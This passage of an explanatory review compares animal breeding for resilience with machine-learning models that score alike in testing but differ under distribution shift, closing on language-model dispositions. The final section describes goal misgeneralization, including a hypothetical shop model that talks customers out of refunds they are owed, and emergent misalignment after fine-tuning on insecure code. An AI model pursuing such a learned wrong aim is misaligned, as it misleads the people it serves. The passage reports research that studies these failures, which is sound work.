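The evidence so far suggests that captivity left burrowing in rats and most wild behaviour in pigs intact but unused. But selection by breeders reduced brooding in laying hens, and selection in the wild seems to have removed some of the variants behind tameness in rabbits. Fear of people probably depends on both genes and upbringing. Feral roosters, quail and guppies are more fearful or alert than domestic ones, but Gering and colleagues note that nobody has systematically worked out how much of such differences comes from learning and how much from evolution.

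The design that Lofgren and colleagues suggest for dogs could also separate the two here. Researchers would raise young from farm and feral stock both in pens and outdoors, then measure, for example, how close a person can get before an animal runs away. The distances in the table are invented.

| Explanation | Farm stock, pen | Farm stock, outdoors | Feral stock, pen | Feral stock, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
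| Wariness was only unused | 2 m | 10 m | 2 m | 10 m |
| The feral population changed genetically | 2 m | 2 m | 10 m | 10 m |
| Both | 2 m | 6 m | 6 m | 10 m |

Comparing only farm animals in pens with feral animals outdoors would give 2 m and 10 m in every case, so the other two groups are needed to distinguish the explanations. The feral parents should have grown up in captivity, so that a mother's life in the wild doesn't affect her young. Chickens would suit the experiment well, because researchers can hatch the eggs in an incubator so that no chick learns from its mother.

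If the feral stock differs genetically, the experiment can't show whether selection or interbreeding with wild relatives caused the difference. To find out, researchers could release animals of purely domestic origin into several enclosures without wild relatives, store DNA from the founders, and sample each generation. If the same gene versions spread in most enclosures, selection is the likely cause, because drift would change different ones in each.

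The choice of animals for comparison also matters. Gering and colleagues point out that many studies compare feral animals with a domestic breed they didn't descend from, so the differences may have existed before the animals escaped. Comparisons with wild animals can mislead too. *Historic samples reveal loss of wild genotype through domestic chicken introgression* finds that wild junglefowl have acquired more and more domestic chicken DNA in modern times, which would make feral chickens look closer to the wild form than they are.

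## Breeding animals that cope with varied environments

Feral mink and rabbits had to cope with the wild or die out, but livestock breeders have to select for that ability deliberately, because selection for output alone doesn't produce it and can reduce it. Until the 1990s, breeding programmes in most countries selected only for production. In *Genetic improvement of resilience in dairy cattle using longitudinal data*, Poppe (2022) reports that this selection, together with better feed and management, raised milk yield by 100 to 125 kg per lactation each year.

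Poppe also summarises the side effects that Rauw and colleagues described in 1998. Dairy cows had become less fertile and less healthy, and poultry suffered more heart failure, bone disorders and deaths. Breeders then added fertility, health and survival to their goals, which meant putting less emphasis on production, and the negative trends have since partly reversed. The new health traits mostly concern single disorders such as mastitis, an infection of the udder, and a cow that resists mastitis may still do badly in a heat wave.

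### Resilience, robustness and tolerance

Berghof, Poppe and Mulder (2019), in *Opportunities to Improve Resilience in Animal Breeding Programs*, define resilience as an animal's capacity to be little affected by a disturbance or to return quickly to its earlier state. Breeders measure it from frequent records, such as daily milk yield. A robust animal combines high production with resilience in a wide range of conditions, so breeders measure robustness by comparing relatives on different farms. Tolerance is how much a given amount of disturbance affects performance, such as the milk a cow loses for each degree of extra heat. Resistance is the ability to limit the disturbance itself, as when a sheep keeps down the number of worms in its gut.

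Some researchers use the words differently. Tiezzi and Maltecca reserve "resilience" for recovery from stress and call an animal robust if stress does not disturb it. Poppe considers the terms often interchangeable because they all describe trouble-free animals.

Some disturbances affect a whole herd, such as a heat wave, and others affect single animals, such as an infection or a fight. Berghof and colleagues cite a genetic correlation of 0.76 between sensitivity to the two kinds. Selecting against sensitivity to one kind should therefore also reduce sensitivity to the other, though less than direct selection would.

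### Selecting across several environments

The first method uses the reaction norm. A breeder estimates each bull's breeding value in two or more environments from daughters on different farms. The breeder then combines these values in an index, weighting each environment by the share of future daughters that will live there. The table shows three invented bulls, with their daughters' advantage over herd mates in kilograms of milk per lactation.

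| Bull | Good farms | Poor farms | Index, half on good farms | Index, 80% on good farms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +500 | −100 | +200 | +380 |
| B | +300 | +200 | +250 | +280 |
| C | +50 | +50 | +50 | +50 |

Bull B is the best choice if half of the daughters will live on poor farms, and bull A if more than 60% will live on good ones. A breeder who selected only for the flattest reaction norm would choose bull C, although bull B's daughters give more milk on both kinds of farm.

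Suppose the genetic correlation between good and poor farms is 0.6, and the breeder knows breeding values equally well in both. If they vary equally too, selection on good farms alone achieves all of the possible gain there and 60% of it on poor farms. Selection on the simple average of the two achieves √((1 + r_g)/2), or 89%, in both. It also leaves the average gap between good and poor farms unchanged, whereas selection on good farms alone widens it. (Developers who train an AI model in varied environments have a similar aim, which a later section covers.)

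Few breeding programmes select on slopes. Poppe knew of only one application in practice, for heat tolerance in Australian dairy cattle.

### Steadiness from day to day

The second method needs no comparison between farms. Milking robots and automatic feeders record each animal every day, so a breeder can measure how far each record deviates from the yield expected that day. Berghof and colleagues proposed four indicators, three of them based on these deviations. The variance of the deviations reflects how severe and how long the drops in yield are. Their autocorrelation, the correlation between one day's deviation and the next day's, reflects how slowly the animal recovers. Their skewness shows whether large drops are more common than large rises. The fourth indicator is the slope of a reaction norm.

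Suppose two cows should each give 30 kg of milk a day for 100 days. One drops to 24 kg for a single day, and the other drops to 27 kg for four days in a row. The variance is about 0.35 for both, because squaring gives more weight to large drops. The autocorrelation is about zero for the first cow and 0.74 for the second.

Expected yield is hard to estimate. A cow that is always slightly ill produces less all year, so a curve fitted to her own records will be too low and she will look steadier than she is. Poppe reduced this problem by giving low-yield days less influence on the curve, but a lasting illness would still lower it.

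Earlier studies mostly estimated the heritability of such variability at 0 to 0.15. Poppe analysed 198,754 Dutch Holsteins in their first lactation and found heritabilities of 0.20 to 0.24 for the log-transformed variance, 0.08 to 0.10 for the autocorrelation and at most 0.02 for skewness. The estimate for variance is probably higher because Poppe used daily records, whereas most earlier studies of milk had only occasional test days. *Potential for quantifying general environmental resilience of dairy cattle in sub-Saharan Africa* reports heritabilities of 0.17 to 0.19 for the variance and 0.05 to 0.07 for the autocorrelation in African dairy herds.

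In Poppe's data, cows with genetically steadier milk yields also had healthier udders, less ketosis (a disorder caused by a shortage of energy) and better fertility. Some of this was due to their lower yield. The genetic correlation between variance and fertility was between −0.34 and −0.40 before adjustment for yield, and between −0.06 and −0.17 after it. The correlation with longevity became stronger after adjustment, at about −0.3, so steadiness seems to help a cow last longer at a given level of production.

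Poppe then checked the indicators against a four-day heat wave in July 2015, using 28,105 cows, and against sudden drops in the average yield of whole herds. Low variance was genetically correlated with smaller losses of milk (0.47 to 0.97), and low autocorrelation with shorter drops and faster recovery (0.28 to 0.97). The same milk records supplied both the indicators and the responses, so the check is not fully independent. A separate comparison of each bull's earlier and later daughters is more reassuring, because the genetic correlation between the two groups was 1 for both indicators. A bull whose first daughters gave steady milk should therefore have later daughters that do too.

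*Getting to grips with resilience* describes research that measured fluctuations in the share of energy each of 5,000 growing pigs used for growth. The heritability of these fluctuations was only 0.05, but pigs with better breeding values for steadiness more often had a high robustness score, which combined survival, vitality and health.

### Rabbits selected for steady litters

In *Selection for environmental variance of litter size in rabbits*, Blasco, Martínez-Álvaro and colleagues (2017) directly tested whether selection for steadiness works, which correlations in farm records can't prove. They bred one line of rabbits for litters of similar size and another for litters of varying size, with about 125 females and 25 males per line in each generation. They calculated the variance of each female's litter sizes and bred from the 20% of females with the lowest variance in the first line and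 the highest in the second.

After ten generations, the lines differed in this variance by 1.67, or 45% of the original average (95% interval 0.85 to 2.53). The heritability was only 0.08, but females differed so much that selection still made progress. Increasing the variance was easier than reducing it. The chosen females exceeded the average by 2.2 per generation in the high line but were only 0.6 below it in the low line, partly because a variance can't fall below zero.

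Selection for low variance did not reduce litter size. In the last generation, the low-variance line had 0.80 more young per litter than the high-variance line (0.34 to 1.26). Selection probably did not cause most of that advantage, because the estimated genetic correlation between variance and litter size was only −0.06, which would account for about 0.1 of the 0.8. Drift alone would typically separate two lines of this size by 0.4 or 0.5 young per litter after ten generations.

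Beloumi, Blasco and colleagues (2020), in *Inflammatory Correlated Response in Two Lines of Rabbit Selected Divergently*, found less inflammation and less infectious disease in the low-variance line after 13 generations of selection. Agea, García and colleagues (2019), in *Litter Survival Differences between Divergently Selected Lines for Environmental Sensitivity in Rabbits*, found that more of that line's young survived to weaning. Both results fit the idea that variable litters are a sign that a female copes badly. But only one line was selected in each direction, so drift could have caused some of these differences. Selecting a second pair of lines in the same way would show which differences recur.

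### Testing animals under challenge

The most direct method is to expose animals to the disturbance and see how they do. Berghof and colleagues cite an experiment in which Putz and colleagues kept pigs where they would catch common diseases. Pigs with a genetic tendency toward more variable daily feed intake also had higher mortality and needed more treatments.

In *Genomic Selection Improves Heat Tolerance in Dairy Cattle* (2016), the Australian researchers Garner, Douglas and colleagues used a challenge to test predictions made from DNA. Their formula predicts how fast a cow's milk yield declines as heat and humidity rise. Some of them had earlier helped to develop it from 11 years of weather data and the milk records of more than 366,000 cows. They applied it to 390 Holsteins in their first lactation and bought the 24 with the highest predicted tolerance and the 24 with the lowest.

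The cows spent four days in climate chambers that simulated a moderate heat wave, at 23 to 32 °C. The researchers balanced the groups for milk yield and did not know which cows were in which group.

| | Predicted tolerant | Predicted susceptible |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in milk yield by day 4 | 12.5% | 17.4% |
| Fall in yield adjusted for energy content, by day 4 | 8.1% | 15.7% |
| Fall in milk yield, two weeks after the heat | 5.1% | 10.2% |
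| Cows removed because of severe heat stress | 0 | 3 |

The tolerant cows also kept a lower body temperature on all four days. Their skin was warmer, which suggests that they were better at releasing heat. The groups had similar yields to begin with, so starting yield does not explain why the tolerant cows lost less milk. However, the experiment compared the top and bottom 6% of the animals, so the difference between two ordinary cows would be smaller. The predictions were only moderately accurate, with an estimated correlation of 0.48 between predicted and true breeding values.

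Breeders in Australia have since used genomic breeding values for heat tolerance to choose bulls, according to *Candidate genes associated with heat stress and breeding strategies*. In *Association of Phenotypic Markers of Heat Tolerance*, Osei-Amponsah, Dunshea and colleagues (2023) found that cows with better values also tended to show signs of heat tolerance in a working herd with milking robots. *Improving Genomic Selection for Heat Tolerance in Dairy Cattle* (Cheruiyot, Haile-Mariam and colleagues, 2022) reviews Australian studies with about 40,000 measured animals and 15 million DNA variants. Researchers hope these studies will improve predictions of heat tolerance.

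### The slick-hair gene

Heat tolerance depends mostly on many genes with small effects, but one gene, which encodes the prolactin receptor, has a large effect. Mutations in this gene give several cattle breeds from the American tropics a short, sleek coat. *Impact of mutations in PRLR for hair weight, circulating prolactin concentrations* (2026) lists six such mutations. All are dominant, so one copy is enough to produce the slick coat, and every calf of a bull with two copies will have it.

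*Perspectives of gene editing for cattle farming in tropical and subtropical regions* describes crosses between short-haired breeds and others, including Holsteins. Short-haired cows in milk had rectal temperatures 0.61 °C lower than normal-haired ones, and short-haired calves were 0.18 to 0.4 °C cooler. Breeders in Puerto Rico and the United States have introduced the slick-hair mutation into Holsteins by crossing. Cheruiyot and colleagues report that Holsteins with slick hair stay cooler in the heat and their milk yield drops less.

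It is less clear whether two copies are better than one. *The relative milk production of dairy cattle in tropical Costa Rica* (2025) reports that cows with two copies gave slightly more milk than cows with one. They were also heavier (527 kg against 503 kg), and some of the animals had received a hormone that stimulates milk production. Since one copy already gives a short coat, the extra milk may have more to do with body size than with heat tolerance.

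The mutation changes a hormone receptor, so breeders need to check for other effects whether they introduce it by crossing or by gene editing. In a group of cattle that included gene-edited animals, *Consequences of gene editing of PRLR on thermotolerance, growth, and male reproduction* (2024) found no difference in blood prolactin between slick and non-slick cattle at seven months. At 18 months, prolactin was somewhat lower in the slick cattle, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

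### What steadiness costs

Poppe found a genetic correlation of 0.75 to 0.79 between variability in milk yield and average yield. By the formula for indirect selection, if a breeder selected cows only for steady yield, at a selection intensity of 1, average yield would fall by about 1 kg a day per generation, from 26.6 kg. The correlation may arise because high-yielding cows have less energy left for coping with disturbances. A simpler explanation is that the same 10% drop is 4 kg for a cow that gives 40 kg and 2 kg for one that gives 20 kg.

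In the second case, the animals with low sensitivity are simply those with low output. In an extreme example, *Genotype × environment interaction in milk traits of Guzerá cattle* (Soares, Peixoto and colleagues, 2025) reports a genetic correlation of 0.998 between the level of milk yield and the slope of the reaction norm in a zebu breed, so selecting for a flat slope would amount to selecting against milk. *Genetic Relationships Among Resilience, Fertility and Milk Production Traits* (2025) reports a correlation of −0.71 between yield and the slope of milk on heat in crossbred cows in sub-Saharan Africa, meaning that high-yielding cows lost more milk as the heat rose.

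A breeder can use these correlations to calculate how much sensitivity varies among animals with the same genetic merit for yield. Among these animals, the standard deviation of a sensitivity measure is √(1 − r²) times its standard deviation across all animals, where r is the measure's genetic correlation with yield.

| Cattle | Measure of sensitivity | Genetic correlation with yield | Variation left at equal yield |
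|---|---|---|---|
| Guzerá | Slope across levels of farm management | 0.998 | 6% |
| Dutch Holsteins | Variance of daily milk | 0.79 | 61% |
| African crossbreds | Slope of milk on heat | −0.71 | 70% |

Dutch and African breeders could therefore select for steadiness while holding yield constant, though progress would be slower. Guzerá breeders have almost no genetic variation in steadiness to select on, and little reason to try, because their animals' milk rankings hardly change between poor and good farms.

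Another remedy is to measure the drops relative to the cow's yield, as *Mapping genes for resilient dairy cows* (2025) suggests. Steadiness does not always conflict with high yield. In the African crossbreds, higher-yielding cows were steadier from day to day, even though they lost more milk in the heat. The genetic correlations between yield and two versions of the variance were −0.25 and −0.81. *Using egg production longitudinal recording to study the genetic background of resilience* (2022) also found that steadier hens laid more eggs. A hen lays at most about one egg a day, so the best layers have little room to vary.

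Estimates of how much selecting for resilience slows overall genetic gain vary widely. Kašná, Zavadilová and Vařeka (2025), in *Genetic Evaluation of Resilience Indicators in Holstein Cows*, cite a simulation in which adding resilience to the breeding goal reduced total genetic gain by 12 to 76%, mainly because milk yield improved more slowly. In their own data on 3,080 Czech cows, steadier milk yield was again associated with lower yield. They estimated the heritability of the variance in yield at 0.13, which is lower than Poppe's figure, but they used only days 50 to 150 of each lactation.

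Cows with steady milk yields may make up for some of the loss over their lives. Poppe found that among cows with the same yield in their first lactation, those with steadier yields were more profitable over their lives. *A Bio-Economic Evaluation of Var, LnVar, and r-Auto Resilience Indicators* (2025) grouped Czech Holsteins by the variance of their milk yield. The group at one end gave 10,783 kg per lactation and lasted 3.02 lactations on average, while the group at the other end gave 11,533 kg and lasted 2.50. Multiplying yield per lactation by the number of lactations gives roughly 32,600 and 28,800 kg, so the group with the lower yield per lactation gave more milk over their lives.

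Farmers also save time on animals that need less attention. Berghof and colleagues calculated the value of this saving for a pig farm with 8 hours of labour a day, where each alert about a pig takes 5 minutes. With 2,000 pigs, resilience was worth more than 60% as much as growth. That result depends on the assumption that labour limits the number of pigs.

### Records from difficult conditions

Each method needs records from animals that have experienced real disturbances. Pig and poultry breeders often keep their breeding stock on very clean farms to protect it from disease, where even a fragile animal can look steady. Poppe describes a study by van der Zande and colleagues in which pigs' activity during a disease challenge predicted illness and death, but their activity beforehand did not. She also cites unpublished work on laying hens, which found low genetic correlations between the steadiness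 of purebred hens on protected farms and that of crossbred hens on commercial ones. The correlations may be low partly because of the crossbreeding rather than the difference in farms.

Breeders can protect their valuable animals and test the animals' relatives on commercial farms or under a disease challenge. The tests have to last long enough to include several kinds of disturbance, since an animal that copes with disease may not cope with heat. Records can also be missing for the days that matter most. If a farm does not record a cow's milk while it treats her for mastitis, the calculation leaves out her worst days of the year.

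Dairy breeders have an easier task because they already collect daily records on working farms. But Poppe's data came only from herds with milking robots, so the estimates leave out farms that could not afford them.

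## Models that score alike in testing and differ in use

A breeder who tests bulls in barns can at least rank them, even if the ranking changes on pasture. Developers who train a model several times, changing only the random seed, may get versions that look interchangeable because their test scores differ by only a few tenths of a percentage point. Some of these versions may still do far worse than others on cases unlike the training data.

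### One recipe, many models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training recipe is underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data. Ordinary testing gives no reason to prefer one of them, and arbitrary details such as the random seed determine which one the developer gets.

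One of their examples is an epidemic forecast. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β measures how fast the disease spreads and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early data determine only this difference. The rate is 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 and D is 10, but also if β is 0.7 and D is 2, so both versions fit the first weeks equally well. However, the standard equations predict that about 30% of the population would be infected at the peak in the first case and less than 5% in the second.

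Models can also fail in use because a misleading cue improved their performance on the training data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Any model that did as well as possible on those pictures would use the ink, so retraining with a new random seed would not help. With underspecification, by contrast, the fault may appear in only some training runs.

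D'Amour and colleagues trained a common image classifier 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On held-out photographs, the versions averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of only 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times as much. When the researchers changed the brightness instead, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points, so the same training procedure gave much more consistent results on some kinds of altered photographs than on others. Scores on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict which versions would do best on the damaged ones, though 50 versions are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

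They also pre-trained BERT, a language model from 2018, five times, and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are in meaning. On the ordinary test of this task, the models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.87 to 0.90. They then checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and repeated this for other professions. The correlation between these ratings and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models. A developer could not have learned from the ordinary test how strongly a particular model relied on stereotypes.

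### A hundred runs of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pre-trained BERT model 100 times to decide whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small final layer. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out examples.

The researchers then tested the runs on sentences designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence follows from another if it uses the same words. This fails when the subject and object are swapped, since "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On such pairs the runs scored between 0% and 66.2%, while guessing would score 50%.

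The runs were reasonably consistent on five of the six main categories of these sentences but differed widely on the sixth, where the shared words suggest the wrong answer. This pattern resembles cryptic variation in worm strains that grew identical organs until researchers disturbed their development.

### Seed variation in newer language models

Language models have grown much larger since 2020, and recent results are mixed. The clearest recent case of the old pattern, in which models score alike in testing but differ in use, comes from speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech model with about 2 billion parameters on 460 hours of recordings. They did this six times, starting from the same weights but using a different random seed each time. On held-out recordings from the same source, the highest and lowest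 word error rates differed by 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a different collection of recordings, they differed by 8.57 points, and the run that scored best on the first test scored worst on the second.

Across three seeds, the results of a version with 8 billion parameters spanned 0.06 points on the first test and 2.66 on Common Voice. Three seeds typically span about two-thirds as much as six, but after allowing for this, the larger model's results still varied only about half as much as the smaller model's. Training the smaller model on 960 hours of more varied recordings also made most differences in error rates between groups of speakers depend less on the seed, while training it on the original 460 hours three times over did not.

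Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, repeated pre-training itself. Because this is too expensive to do many times with a large model, they pre-trained 278 small models on statements about the distances and directions between cities, then fine-tuned each on a new kind of question about angles. Each fine-tuning question involved four cities from the same group, either the Americas or the rest of the world. They then tested the models on questions that mixed cities from both groups.

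All 278 models finished pre-training with errors within a band of 5%, but their accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Only 15 exceeded 0.30. Choosing the models with the lowest pre-training error would hardly have helped, because the best tenth contained only two of those 15. The seed used in pre-training mattered much more than the seed used in fine-tuning.

Yang and Park traced the difference to how the models represented the cities internally. When they trained two poor models to imitate a good model's internal representation, accuracy after fine-tuning rose to 0.28 and 0.27. Training them to imitate the good model's outputs instead left accuracy at about 0.07. The imitation result also held in two small language models trained on ordinary text. The sevenfold range in accuracy was measured only on the artificial task, so it is not an estimate for commercial systems.

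Other studies found little variation. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025) compared 50 pre-training runs of language models with 14 to 410 million parameters. Training was similar across seeds, apart from a few outliers. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports results for a 14-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on mathematics with three seeds and tested on nine benchmarks, including some on programming, following instructions and truthfulness. At the end of training, the standard deviation between seeds was at most 1.6 points on the eight benchmarks scored in percentages. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports results for models trained by reinforcement learning on programming problems. The standard deviation between seeds was below 0.5 points for models with 32 billion parameters and 0.7 to 1.0 points for models with 7 billion.

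Three seeds are enough for a rough estimate of ordinary variation, but they easily miss rare outcomes, good or bad. In Yang and Park's experiment, only 15 of 278 runs turned out well. At that rate, three runs would include a good one only 15% of the time.

The seed can also affect some behaviours but not others. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the 35-billion-parameter model wrote its reasoning in Greek with all three seeds, averaging 132 to 152 words, but the share of questions it never answered in the requested form ranged from 3% to 41%. A model's stable average score, or one stable behaviour, is therefore weak evidence that its other behaviours are stable. None of these studies repeated the full training of one of today's largest models, so how much those models would vary is unknown.

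### The counterpart of the genetic correlation

Breeders use the genetic correlation between two environments to summarize how much genotypes change rank. The nearest equivalent for models is the correlation, over a set of models, between their in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores. For example, a developer could train four runs of one recipe and compare their scores before and after a shift.

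| Run | Score in testing | Score after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| A | 84.1 | 60 |
| B | 84.2 | 12 |
| C | 84.3 | 45 |
| D | 84.4 | 20 |

The runs rank D, C, B, A from best to worst in testing and A, C, D, B after the shift. Run A moves three places, B one, C none and D two. The squares of these moves add up to 14, so Spearman's formula for rank correlation gives 1 − (6 × 14)/(4 × 15) = −0.4. A developer who chose D for its test score would get 20 after the shift, whereas a run picked at random would average about 34.

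The negative sign means little with only four runs. If the order after the shift were random, 9 of the 24 possible orders would give −0.4 or lower. The result is weak evidence that higher test scores do harm, but the developer has no reason to trust a lead of 0.1 points.

D'Amour and colleagues estimated this correlation with far more models in human genetics. They built 1,000 formulas that predicted the pressure inside a person's eye from DNA. Neighbouring genetic variants usually occur together, so a formula can use any of several variants with almost the same result. All the formulas did about equally well on held-out British participants. The rank correlation between their accuracy in this group and in participants classed as non-British was only 0.135 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.20). If the scores follow a bell curve, about 45% of pairs of formulas would rank in opposite orders in the two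 groups, compared with 50% if the two rankings were unrelated.

### When better models stay better

Across more varied models, the correlation between scores on familiar and new data is often close to 1. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models of many types and sizes, mostly image classifiers, and tested them on both kinds of data. They stretched the scale near 0% and 100%, where scores have little room to vary, and fitted straight lines. The R² in the table is the share of the variation in new-data scores that the line accounts for.

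| Task | New data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects (CIFAR-10) | Photographs gathered in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst-scoring region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife, pre-trained models | Cameras in other places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife, models without pre-training | Cameras in other places | 63 | 0.536 |

Most models scored lower on the new data but stayed in nearly the same order. Similarly, the South African cows gave much less milk on pasture, but the bulls' ranking hardly changed. Where this pattern holds, a developer can choose the model with the clearly better test score and expect it to do better on the new data too.

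The pattern did not hold for images of tissue from breast cancer patients. Models that were 95% correct on images from familiar hospitals scored between about 50%, which is chance, and 95% on images from a new one. Averaging ten runs of each type of model did not remove the variation, so the random seed was not the only cause.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) studied these images more closely in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They retrained the last layer of ten pre-trained networks, using ten seeds and ten training lengths for each. For nearly all the networks, the versions that scored higher on the familiar hospitals tended to score lower on the new one. The pattern became clearer when they also trained versions to rely on different features of the images. They found some negative correlation in four of five further datasets.

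This can happen when a model relies on the backgrounds of photographs. If cows mostly stand on grass in the training and test photographs but on sand in the new ones, relying on grass raises the test score and lowers the score on the new ones. Choosing models by test score then favours the wrong ones, much as success in the Hood River hatchery seemed to favour steelhead whose offspring did badly in the river.

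The choice of models can hide a negative correlation. When Teney and colleagues kept only the longest-trained versions and plotted all ten networks together, the downward pattern disappeared, which is a good reason to look at each network separately. But many of their clearest examples came from a method that deliberately produces unusual models, so negative correlations may be less common among the models developers would normally consider.

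A high overall correlation can also hide the opposite pattern within part of the new data. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied models that detect abnormalities in chest X-rays. Across all 71,433 X-rays from a new source, the correlation between the models' scores on familiar data and their scores on the new X-rays was 0.86. On 55,000 of the new X-rays, it was −0.60. The models with better overall scores must therefore have gained enough on the other X-rays to make up for doing worse on these.

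The researchers searched for a subset with a negative correlation, so finding one is less surprising than it sounds. But they checked it on models they had not used in the search, and random subsets kept the positive correlation. In a set of photographs, paintings and sketches, the same search found a clearly negative correlation in only about 6 to 8% of the images, so the method doesn't find large subsets with a negative correlation in every dataset.

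*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation between accuracy in testing and accuracy under shift negative. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* reports that most leading tests of distribution shift don't include shifts that make a model less accurate if it relies on shortcuts. The high correlations in such tests may reflect the shifts that researchers chose as much as those that models encounter in use.

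### Why near-equal models can show no correlation

Miller's high correlations are compatible with the near-zero ones among runs of a single recipe, because a correlation depends on how much the models differ. Suppose scores after a shift rise by one point for each point in testing, with random scatter around that line. If σ is the standard deviation of the test scores and s that of the scatter, the correlation is

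r = σ / √(σ² + s²)

| Standard deviation of test scores | Correlation if s = 2 | Correlation if s = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points (very different models) | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| 1 point | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 points (runs of one recipe) | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Every row of a column has the same line and the same scatter. The scatter hardly matters when the models differ greatly in ability, but it makes up nearly all the variation after the shift when they are almost equal. The same effect lowered the correlation among the heavily used American bulls, which were similar in merit.

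A correlation near zero among near-equal runs is therefore not alarming by itself. With s = 2, about 95% of such runs would score within 4 points of their average after the shift, so picking the wrong one would matter little. With s = 15, that range would widen to about 30 points on either side of the average. A developer should check both the correlation and the spread of scores after the shift.

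Chance variation in the test scores weakens the correlation further. Any two of McCoy's 100 runs gave different answers to about 7% of the 9,815 held-out examples. Even if all the runs would be equally accurate over a much larger test, this much disagreement could make the best and worst scores differ by about 0.9 points. The observed difference was 1.2 points, so most of the ranking on that test may have been due to chance.

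*On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) measured the role of luck by fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on one task. For the smaller model, test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation of the runs' true accuracy was only 0.21. Real differences therefore accounted for about 7% of the variance in scores (the square of 0.21/0.80). Runs that scored in the top 15% on one set of examples beat the average run by only 0.09 points on another set from the same task. For the larger model, real differences made up about 86% of the variance, so runs of the same training recipe do sometimes differ in lasting ways that an ordinary test can detect.

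### What models make easier to measure

That 7% looks like a heritability. Breeders estimate heritability from relatives, but developers don't need to, because they can copy a model exactly and test the copies under as many conditions as they like. In the invented example, run A scores about 26 points above the average of the four runs after the shift. If the test is long enough that luck has little effect, every copy of A has the same advantage. If A were a cow and the heritability were 0.25, her offspring by an equally good bull would be expected to keep only about a quarter of that advantage.

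Longer tests reduce chance error in the scores without changing the model. When Ginjala and colleagues enlarged their accent test from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the uncertainty about each run's gap between accent groups shrank to about a ninth of what it had been. The standard deviation of that gap across seeds hardly changed, going from 1.27 to 1.22, because it came from lasting differences between the runs.

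Researchers can also run new tests on old models, whereas breeders can't test last decade's cows in a new environment. McCoy and colleagues published all 100 of their runs. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that later researchers found two separate groups of solutions among them, one for the runs that did relatively well on sentences with the same words and one for the runs that failed on them. Van der Wal and colleagues released about 7,000 saved versions from their pre-training runs, which others can test in the same way.

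A good random seed has no equivalent of a breeding value. Yang and Park recombined the starting weights and data orders of ten of their runs. A run's original score didn't predict how well its starting weights did with other data orders, or its data order with other starting weights. A run's success depended on the combination of the two, like the combinations of genes that an animal can't reliably pass on. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) likewise found that none of five seeds, including 42, which some researchers believe is lucky, was consistently best across tasks.

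Testing copies of a model shows how that model behaves, but not how the next run of the same training recipe will turn out. To predict that, a developer needs to test several runs, just as a breeder judges a bull by several of his daughters. In the invented example, scores after the shift have a standard deviation of about 22 points across runs, so four runs give the recipe's average with a standard error of about 11 points. Reducing that error to 3 points would take about 55 runs.

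## How language models' trained dispositions change in new settings

Two models trained with the same recipe can differ in accuracy after a distribution shift. They can also differ in their dispositions, which are stable tendencies such as refusing to help with a crime or warning a user about a risk. Developers establish many dispositions by fine-tuning, and these can change in a new setting even if the model's skills do not.

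### Losing a skill and pursuing the wrong aim

Suppose most refund claims in a shop's training data were invalid, and the shop's model learned to reject claims. Then the shop sells a faulty batch, and most new claims are valid. If the model doesn't understand the new complaints and gives muddled answers, it has lost competence. If it understands them but politely talks customers out of refunds the shop owes them, it is as competent as before but has the wrong aim. This second failure is harder to notice than muddled answers, so it can mislead customers for months.

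*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes goal misgeneralization as optimizing for a goal that improves performance in training but differs from what people intended. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated it in 2022 with programs trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In their best-known example, a program learned to play a game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the program still avoided the obstacles skilfully but ran to the right-hand end instead of collecting the coin.

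A language model's weights are its closest counterpart to a genotype. If researchers keep the weights fixed and change only the prompt, they measure points on one model's reaction norm, as in the test of one program with the coin in two places. To find variation among genotypes, they have to give several models the same prompts.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow task can change dispositions unrelated to that task. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 6,000 artificial coding tasks. In each task, a user asked for help and received code with a security flaw, without any warning about it. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code in more than 80% of held-out tasks.

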